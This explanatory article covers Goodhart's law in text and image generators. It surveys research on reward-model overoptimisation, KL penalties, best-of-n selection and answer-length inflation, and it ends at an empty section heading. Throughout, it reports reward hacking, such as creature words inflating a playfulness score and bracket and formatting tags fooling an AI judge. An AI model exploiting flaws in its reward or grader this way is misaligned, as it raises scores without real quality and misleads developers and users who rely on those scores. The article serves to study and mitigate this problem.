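# Goodhart's law in generated text and images: what is lost when outputs are optimised for measurable features

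## How a measured feature can displace the quality it stands for

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Developers of text and image generators often want helpful answers or good pictures but cannot measure these qualities directly, so they optimise for something they can measure, such as a word count, a required format or a score from another model. Such a stand-in is a proxy feature. People also value qualities of the output that the proxy feature does not record (its unmeasured qualities), and these can get worse while the proxy improves. The result depends largely on how hard the developer pushes, so an important question is whether it helps to give the proxy feature only a limited influence instead of maximising it or requiring an exact value.

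ChatGPT for a time offered a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained using a reward signal meant to encourage playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. Creature words were therefore an easy way to score well on playfulness. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the uses of "goblin". The habit also appeared in answers given without that personality, probably because later training reused text that the models had written. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so for that model the company relied on an instruction in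 the prompt.

Image scorers can favour conventionally attractive pictures over what the user asked for. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPSv3, a model that scores pictures by how much people in general would like them, gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images typically get 10 to 15. For a request for a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus, HPSv3 gave 14.56 to a conventional picture that ignored the gloom and 11.89 to the dark picture the request described. Generators tuned towards scores like this often return attractive images to people who have explicitly asked for dark or blurry ones. Guo and colleagues regard the scorer as working the way its makers intended. One image-model company, Black Forest Labs, in *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, has advertised a model as overcoming the "oversaturated 'AI look'".

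### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a paper on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in its volumes from a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, on the auditing of British universities.

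Neither sentence explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In a simple model, the proxy is M = G + noise, where G is the quality actually wanted, so selecting outputs with a high M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. If quality and noise vary equally across a chatbot's poems, each following a bell curve, a poem that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. In this model, the chosen poem is still better than an average one, just less good than its score suggests, so noise of this kind cannot explain cases where quality falls.

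In extremal Goodhart, quality can fall because optimisation carries the output into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among the answers a chatbot ordinarily gives, a 300-word answer may well contain more useful information than a 50-word one. But a developer can infer very little from this about 3,000-word answers, where the extra length may be padding. The assumed relationship may have been a simplification that was accurate only over the usual range, or the relationship may really change past some point.

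Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy and thereby breaks the link that made it informative. The image company Krea, whose account appears in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), found that a widely used scorer called LAION Aesthetics leans heavily towards blurry backgrounds, among other things. One plausible explanation is that skilled photographers often blur their backgrounds and also take good photographs, so that blur and quality go together in a collection of human work. A generator that adds blur raises the score without acquiring any of the skill. (Manheim and Garrabrant's own comparison is a teacher who changes the grades. The numbers go up, and nobody has learned anything.)

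Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. If a company uses an AI grader to rank product descriptions, a seller who knows this can generate descriptions full of phrases the grader scores highly. The seller wants sales, and the ranking becomes less useful to the company as more sellers do the same. Reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting its flaws without improving what it was meant to measure, need not be adversarial, because a generator in training need not have any aims. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, even if it did so by exploiting a flaw. The goblins look more like a causal or extremal case than an adversarial one.

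### How generators produce outputs

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers, and the model in effect assigns a probability to each.

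Most image generators start from random noise. To train a diffusion model, developers add known amounts of noise to real images, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, as *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) explains, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a picture remains. The network also takes a text prompt as input, so that the noise becomes the requested scene.

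Flow matching, a close relative, draws a straight line from noise to image. In the notation of *Flow-Direct* (2026), with x(0) for the noise and x(1) for the image, the points on the line are

x(t) = (1 − t) · x(0) + t · x(1), for t from 0 to 1.

The network learns a velocity v, which gives the direction and speed at which a half-formed image should move at time t. To generate a picture, the program takes many short steps, each computed as x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · v. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the noise-removing and flow-based accounts as complementary descriptions of the same family of models. Both build an image in stages, so a developer can intervene at many points.

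### Reward models and the ways of pushing a generator

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a beautiful picture, so developers often train a second model to supply a score. This is the reward model. People (or another AI) look at two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns scores r that predict the choices. The usual assumption, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

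probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean each output has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 points to about 88%. The reward model thus learns which outputs people picked, but not directly why. The outputs it learns from usually came from the reference model, which is the generator before it was optimised for the score. Once optimisation produces outputs unlike any in the comparisons, the reward model still scores them, but with much less evidence to support the scores.

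Developers have four main ways to push outputs towards a high score or another proxy feature. The most thorough is to retrain the model that generates them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then have the first model generate answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The change is permanent and can affect outputs well beyond the cases that prompted it, as OpenAI found with its goblins.

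Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the generator. With n = 16, the kept output ranks on average at about the 94th percentile of the generator's ordinary output by proxy score. Because it still comes from the unaltered generator, there is a limit to how strange it can be. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning usually moves a generator much further from the reference model than best-of-n does.

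A developer can also rewrite the prompt to ask for a shorter answer or a warmer photograph, or to tell the model to leave out goblins. This takes little effort, but how well it works depends on how closely the generator follows instructions.

The remaining option is to intervene during generation. A program can change the probabilities of the next token or alter the path of a partly formed image. *NAGO* (2026), a flow-matching method that can take noisy measurements into account, is one example. At each step, the program computes the ordinary velocity and adds a correction that pulls the result towards agreement with the measurements. An adjustable number sets the size of the correction. Such a number is called the steering strength, whatever feature generation is pushed towards.

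### KL divergence

All of these methods except a very gentle one will change the generator's outputs noticeably, and researchers want a figure for how much. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For an optimised generator P and a reference model Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

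where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. In words: take an output from the optimised generator, ask how many times more likely it has become than it was under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over the optimised generator's outputs. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the divergence.

Suppose a reference model opens its letters with "Dear" half the time and "Hello" the other half, and after training it writes "Dear" 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives 0.51. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, though Lambert observes that people in the field routinely call it one. In the first order, it grows especially fast when the trained model often produces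 something that the reference model almost never would.

That property makes it useful as a brake. A KL penalty is a cost, added during training, that grows as the generator moves away from the reference model. The quantity to maximise becomes

reward model's score − λ · KL(optimised generator ‖ reference model),

and the developer chooses λ. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) gives two reasons for such a constraint: it keeps the generator near the region where the reward model had good training data, and it stops the outputs collapsing into a few high-scoring responses. The penalty has no way of telling a good change from a bad one, however. It charges for both.

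### Hard and soft targets

A hard target is a feature that the system maximises without limit, or that must take a specific value whatever else is lost. A soft target has limited influence on the output, and other considerations can outweigh it. Length is a hard target if a program rejects every answer that is not exactly 500 words long, or if the reward keeps rising with each extra word. It is a soft target if the reward mildly favours answers of around 500 words but a question that needs only 40 words can still get a 40-word answer.

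The methods above do not sort neatly into the two kinds, because the strength of each can be adjusted. A KL penalty makes the reward model's score a soft target when λ is large, but has little effect when λ is close to 0. Best-of-10,000 sampling selects for the score more strongly than best-of-4. At low strength, steering leaves most of the picture to be determined by the generator, but at very high strength it can override everything else in the picture.

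### Why unmeasured qualities lose out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a simple mathematical model of what happens when an objective omits some of what a person values. The world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. The proxy depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those. All L attributes draw on the same limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The model's only assumption about the optimiser is that it eventually drives the proxy as high as the resources allow.

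Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If an unmeasured attribute were still above its floor in that state, lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource to spend on a measured attribute. The new state would be possible and have a higher proxy score, so the supposed final state did not have the highest score. The optimiser lowers unmeasured attributes because doing so frees resources that can raise the proxy score, and the loss does not reduce that score.

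In an invented example, an essay has four qualities: coverage of the set keywords, number of facts, depth of argument and individuality of voice. A grading program measures the first two and ignores the others. The writer has limited space and effort, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four qualities at 100. No quality can go below 0, and the essay's total value is the sum of all four. Keywords and facts start at 3 each, and argument and voice at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. The table shows what happens as the writer raises the measured pair and less of the 100 is left for the unmeasured pair.

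| Keywords and facts (each) | Argument and voice (each) | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the grading program improves the essay, which was short of facts, because giving up a little argument makes room for many more of them. At 5 the gains and losses balance, and the total reaches its maximum of 20. Beyond that, the proxy score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Quality falls fastest at the end, where raising the measured pair from 7 to its limit of 7.07 adds about 0.14 to the proxy score and takes nearly 2 points off the total. Researchers have since measured curves with the same general shape in real chatbots.

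Suppose the writer in this example pursues a soft target, maximising the proxy score minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight times the squared distance the essay has moved from its first draft, counting all four qualities. A weight of about 0.15 happens to stop the essay at the best point, with all four qualities at 5. With half that weight, the two measured qualities rise to 5.9 and the total is 19.6. With twice the weight, they stop at 4.2 and the total is 19.8. The weight can therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the essay still improves on its first draft. At a weight of 0.01, however, the penalty barely restrains the writer, and the total falls to 15.7. Real systems could not compute this penalty, because it depends on qualities that by assumption nobody can measure. They can instead compute a KL penalty, which registers any shift in the outputs, including shifts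 in qualities for which no one has a score.

Theorem 1 makes two assumptions. The first is that more of the proxy is always better. This excludes a required format, because once the output fits the format there is no reason to adjust it further, although fitting it may already have used up space or effort. The second is that the trade-off applies to a given generator that is already near the shared limit. Guo and colleagues report that Google's Nano Banana image model does well at both conventionally attractive pictures and deliberately unattractive ones, which suggests that a better generator can sometimes have more of both.

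Theorem 1 shows that the final state is lopsided, but not that it is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives a stronger result under one condition. For any level of utility, however low, the set of states that respect the resource limit and reach at least that level, ignoring the floors, must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a change pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Theorem 2 states that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, optimisation eventually pushes utility down to that level or below, provided that the floor of an unmeasured attribute is low enough. The essay does not illustrate this unlimited loss, because its qualities cannot fall below 0.

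### A philosophical objection

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in 2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the general framework and Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation of proxy failure because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee that anything gets worse. The harm in Theorem 2 depends on low floors, and actual floors may be high. Neth's example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, with a total value of x + y, floors of 0, and a limit of 20 on 2^x + 2^y. Maximising happiness alone leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Someone who began with 3 of each drops from a total of 6 to 4.25, while someone who began with 2 of each gains slightly. Compactness holds in both cases. Similarly, a weak first draft of the essay with all four qualities at 3 has a total of 12, and maximising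 only keywords and facts would raise it to 14.1.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If there is a limit to how bad an essay can be, and presumably there is, then compactness fails and Theorem 2 does not apply, but proxy failure can still happen. Neth maps the sum x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. The optimiser still goes to the same lopsided corner, which is just as inferior to the balanced optimum, even though the compactness condition no longer holds.

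Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one unmeasured feature is above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy never yields the best outcome. Maximising it may still be better than doing nothing, so Neth adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some unmeasured feature is above its floor now and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Under this condition, a process that maximises the proxy must eventually make things worse than they were at the start.

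The essay with the good first draft passes this test. If voice falls to 0, the other three qualities can together reach at most 17.3, which is less than the 18.8 the essay started with. The feeble draft fails because 17.3 is well above 12. The test seems a better guide to when to worry than compactness. It implies that the danger lies in outputs that already have unmeasured qualities worth losing, as a capable generator's ordinary outputs often do.

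Theorem 1 and a more modest claim about harm survive the objection. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run and give no rate, so a developer cannot use them to predict whether quality will start to fall after a hundred training steps or a million. For practice, Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means pushing the best available proxy, stopping when overall value starts to fall, and looking for a better proxy. The fall is hard to detect because effects may be delayed and nobody measures the qualities at stake. For generated text and images, the warning has to come from a held-out evaluator, a judge or metric that played no part in the optimisation. In the essay, such a judge would have to detect a drop from 20 to 19.5 while the proxy score rose from 10 to 12.

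## Chatbot answers optimised against a simulated human judge

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes a great many human judgments, because the differences between answers are small and researchers must measure them repeatedly as the optimisation proceeds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting these judgments by using a model to simulate the human judge.

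Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for checking and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter generator for a proxy's score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. As with human judges, the gold model's preferences influenced the generator's answers only through the proxy.

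### Two curves with a peak

The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here R is the gold score, set so that the reference model averages 0, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data. Roughly, α describes how much optimising against the proxy raises the gold score at first, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain.

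Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the gold score is back at 0, and the selected answers are no better than the reference model's ordinary ones. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β · log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). This curve returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the peak distance. (The formula breaks down very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

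For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the divergence. Rank all the generator's possible answers by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Choosing the best of n makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers. That equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. The result is

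KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, the KL divergence is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), and the distance d is 1.9. For n = 10,000, the divergence is 8.2 nats and d is 2.9, so a hundred times as many answers increase the distance by only about half. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the formula is strictly an upper bound. A generator can produce the same answer twice, and repeats reduce the effect of choosing among answers.

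With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers would waste computing power and make the chosen answers worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so divergence in nats cannot be used to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score.

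As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly and the peak came later and higher. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, which suggests that small and large proxies guided training about equally well at first and differed mainly in how long they kept doing so. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but going over the same comparisons four times did not.

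The size of the generator mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter generator started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. These are only two sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

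### A KL penalty as a soft target

The reinforcement learning runs described so far had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues added one in a separate set of runs, an early test of whether a softer target reduces the damage. The penalised generators stopped moving at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence they had the same gold score as unpenalised generators, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They also had a higher proxy score at each divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores without improving quality.

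A penalty of the right strength would still have stopped the generator near the peak, but so would ending an unpenalised run at the same point. Either way, the developer would need to know where the peak was. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Their training algorithm also limits how far each update can move the generator from its recent behaviour, so even the runs without a penalty had some restraint.

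### Training directly on preferences

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers that someone has compared, and adjusts the generator to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. Its derivation includes a KL penalty, whose weight the developer sets. Removing the separate reward model may not prevent overoptimisation.

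In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven penalty weights and generators of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared each summary with one from the dataset. With all three methods, as the penalty loosened and the generator moved further from its starting point, the share of comparisons it won rose and then fell. Under the looser penalties, most generators performed best after a quarter of one pass through the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates.

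The size of the generator made a clear difference, unlike in the 2022 experiment. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, hardly did so at all. One likely reason is that under DPO the generator acts as its own reward model, so enlarging it also enlarges the proxy.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how weakly the comparisons constrain the model. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen a third answer, C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any model that also does so minimises the DPO loss, whether it splits its output evenly between them or almost always produces C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so a great many answers are, like C, never judged.

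Length was an obvious possible cause, since generators trained this way tend to write longer and longer answers. But when Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length to the training of the 2.8-billion model, the curve shifted and the hump remained, so there were evidently other loopholes. They thought the correction might even have made overoptimisation worse. The usual training statistics gave no warning either, since for a model of a given size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones was clearly related to the win rate.

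### Softer selection

Best-of-n is convenient for trying a softer target because a developer can change n at any time. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to an auction won by the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The more answers a program scores, the more likely the winner is one the proxy has overrated.

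In a toy example, true quality rises with the proxy score up to the 92nd percentile, then drops sharply to 0 at the top. On a scale where the best possible answer is worth 1, a random answer is worth 0.19 on average. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score yields an average of 0.68 from 12 or 13 random answers, 0.27 from 100, and 0.03 from 1,000, which is much worse than choosing at random.

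Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways quality can change as n grows. It can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. The pattern depends on whether a higher proxy score means a better answer near the bottom of the range and near the top. Quality rises and then falls when proxy scores separate bad answers from decent ones but are unreliable for the very best.

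Their theorem that a best-of-n curve can turn at most once, however true quality varies with proxy score, is too strong. Suppose quality is 0 for the tenth of answers with the lowest proxy scores, 1 from there to the median, 0.7 from the median to the 90th percentile and 0.8 above that. Average quality then rises from 0.76 at n = 1 to 0.78 at n = 2, falls to 0.75 at n = 5 and then rises towards 0.8. Such an irregular relationship may be rare, but a developer who stops at the first decline cannot be sure of having found the best n.

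The softer version of best-of-n still scores n answers, but it draws one at random with the odds tilted towards high scores:

probability of choosing answer i = exp(s · rᵢ) / Σ exp(s · rⱼ),

where rᵢ is the proxy score of answer i, the sum runs over all n answers, and s sets the strength of the tilt. At s = 0 every answer has the same chance, and as s grows the method turns into ordinary best-of-n. With three answers scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and s = 5, their chances are 57%, 35% and 8%. The proxy's favourite usually wins, but a slightly overrated answer no longer wins every time.

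Khalaf and colleagues tested this with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model. For some proxies, they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, which made the rise and fall more pronounced. Where the rise and fall occurred, softened selection with a well-chosen s reached about the same peak as ordinary best-of-n, then stayed almost level as n increased. Where the proxy was misleading throughout, the best s was 0, which means ignoring the proxy.

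To choose s, their procedure needs a sample of answers with true quality scores, perhaps from a more expensive judge. Anyone with such a sample could instead use it to find the best n. Softening therefore works much as the KL penalty did for Gao and colleagues. It prevents the loss of quality from optimising too long, provided someone has already measured where that loss begins. A later test on robot-control models, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), found only a modest benefit from softening, and no single strength was best on both of its measures for every type of scoring error.

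These language experiments all used a model to judge the answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead used questions with known answers. Their 3-billion-parameter generator attempted school mathematics problems up to 512 times each, and a reward model picked which attempt to keep. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at 512 attempts. On a harder and more varied set of reasoning questions, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%. Overoptimisation therefore also occurs when the results are checked against known answers rather than graded by another model.

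*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains such declines by comparing the highest scores that right and wrong answers receive. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are twice as spread out. The top-scoring answer is probably right among a handful of attempts but probably wrong among thousands, because wrong answers receive nearly all the extreme scores.

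To remedy this, Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. The worse its prediction for a new answer, the more points the program subtracts, because the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model can judge reliably. On the mathematics problems, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On the reasoning questions, choosing by the adjusted score ended at 11.0%, while choosing by familiarity alone ended at 22.1%, so the reward model made the choices worse there.

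### KL penalties in later training

In some newer results, the KL penalty worked better than it did in the 2022 experiment. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained generators with no penalty, with a KL penalty and with their own alternative. The table shows three of their comparisons: how often a 3-billion-parameter model's chat answers beat reference answers, and how often two smaller models solved mathematics problems.

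| Training | Chat answers, learned reward model (3 billion) | Mathematics, AI judge as reward (1.5 billion) | Mathematics, rule-based reward (0.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 44.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% | 56.2% |

The AI judge in these experiments was easy to fool. Generators trained without a KL penalty learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented formatting tags that earned high marks, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up giving almost no correct answers. The penalty prevented most of that damage. The rule-based reward, which automatically checked the final answer and its format, left much less to exploit. With that reward, the penalty mainly held back the 0.5-billion-parameter model and made almost no difference to the larger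 one. A KL penalty seems worthwhile when the proxy is easy to exploit, and less so when the proxy is close to the real goal.

Ackermann and colleagues also stopped the chat runs early, based on their win rates during training. Runs with the penalty still did better than runs without it, so the penalty appears to have done more here than early stopping could. This differs from Gao and colleagues' result, possibly because of the settings they warned about.

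Gradient regularisation discourages places where a tiny change to the generator would change the score sharply, regardless of how far the generator has moved. The reasoning is that real quality rarely jumps when an answer barely changes, so a narrow spike in the score probably reflects a flaw in the proxy. A broad region of high scores is more trustworthy, though Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy could be wrong there too.

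They found further evidence that distance from the original generator is a poor guide. During training, they periodically replaced the reference model with the current generator, so that the penalty applied only to recent changes. On Reddit summaries scored by a gold model, a 1-billion-parameter generator trained this way won 78.1% of comparisons, against 62.2% with a fixed reference model, and no fixed penalty of any strength matched that result.

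Several recent large training runs have dropped the KL penalty, mostly where a program can check the answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty does not address the underlying problem, because the generator is still optimised for the same flawed score, only within a smaller region. The alternative is to improve the score.

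In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected fresh comparisons on the optimised generator's answers, retrained the proxy and repeated the process for four rounds. After one round, a generator pushed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats scored worse than it had at the start. After four rounds, scores stayed positive even at high divergence, though some overoptimisation remained and the gains levelled off after the third round. The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the reference model each round. Generators that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better proxy.

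### What a simulated judge can show about people

Using a gold model in place of human judges lets researchers measure quality thousands of times and vary one factor at a time, which would be too expensive with people. These experiments measure the quality lost by optimising answers against a proxy that learned from the gold model. They cannot detect any further loss caused by differences between the gold model and what people actually want.

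Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles, and it scored 0.55. The pothole answer was better by the experiment's own standard, though most people would presumably prefer the sponge. The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes because they are built alike, in which case the experiment would understate how inaccurate a proxy can be.

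*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares simulated judges with real ones by optimising generators on preferences from crowdworkers, from a varied pool of 13 AI annotators with random errors added, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. With the crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued, so overoptimisation does happen with human judges. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern. The single GPT-4 prompt did not, and someone relying on it would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer than it was.

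GPT-4's judgments matched the majority human judgment 68% of the time, slightly more often than another human's did. But GPT-4 was far more consistent than people are, and the researchers suspect that human inconsistency degrades the reward model and so makes the decline start earlier. Inconsistency cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent and their generators still overoptimised.

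The noisy pool reproduced overoptimisation better than the other simulated judges, but training on its preferences did not improve answers in human evaluation. When people compared answers with those of an older OpenAI model, a generator trained on the noisy pool's preferences won 43% of the time, about the same as one with no preference training (44%). The win rate was 50% after training on GPT-4's preferences and 55% after training on human preferences.

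## Answer length as a target

Length is one of the easiest properties of an answer to measure, and it has a loose connection with quality. People who compare two answers choose the longer one slightly more often. A reward model trained on their choices gives long answers higher scores, and a generator optimised for those scores writes more and more. Developers often respond by penalising length, but this can make answers worse too. (Rafailov and colleagues' length correction, for example, did not stop overoptimisation.)

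### Rewarding long answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons of answers to general questions, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic comparisons of conversational replies. They used reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a KL penalty. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on the general questions, from 203 to 257 on the technical ones and from 59 to 94 in conversation.

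Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the higher reward came from length by sorting the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing answers from before and after training within each band. When length was held roughly constant this way, only 2% of the increase in reward remained on the general questions, compared with 27% in conversation and 53% on the technical questions, where the original answers were already close to the length limit.

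They then discarded the learned reward model and used length alone as the reward:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for the general questions, 250 for the technical ones and 120 for conversation. The reward is 1 when an answer has exactly L tokens, and falls at the same rate whether the answer is longer or shorter. A panel of AI annotators compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model. The table shows how often each method won.

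| Method | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length alone, with a KL penalty | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length alone, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight ordinary answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from thousands of preferences. The AI annotators may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. On general questions and in conversation, the model trained on length with a KL penalty won more often than the longest of eight ordinary answers, even though its answers were shorter on average. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so that the model had to lengthen its answers by adding description. Removing the penalty lowered the win rate in conversation by 13 percentage points.

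Newer models still show the effect. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, against a recent reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2. Its average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a collection of difficult user requests, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Its score, which the researchers did not adjust for length, rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The same training raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered its length-adjusted win rate on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, from 40.1% to 33.9%.

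Early attempts to prevent this growth had little success. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, a conversation dataset, average length fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but the answers won only 44% of comparisons with those of the unpenalised model. They also tried balancing the preference data so that long answers did not usually win. For the general questions, this reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

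### Penalising long answers

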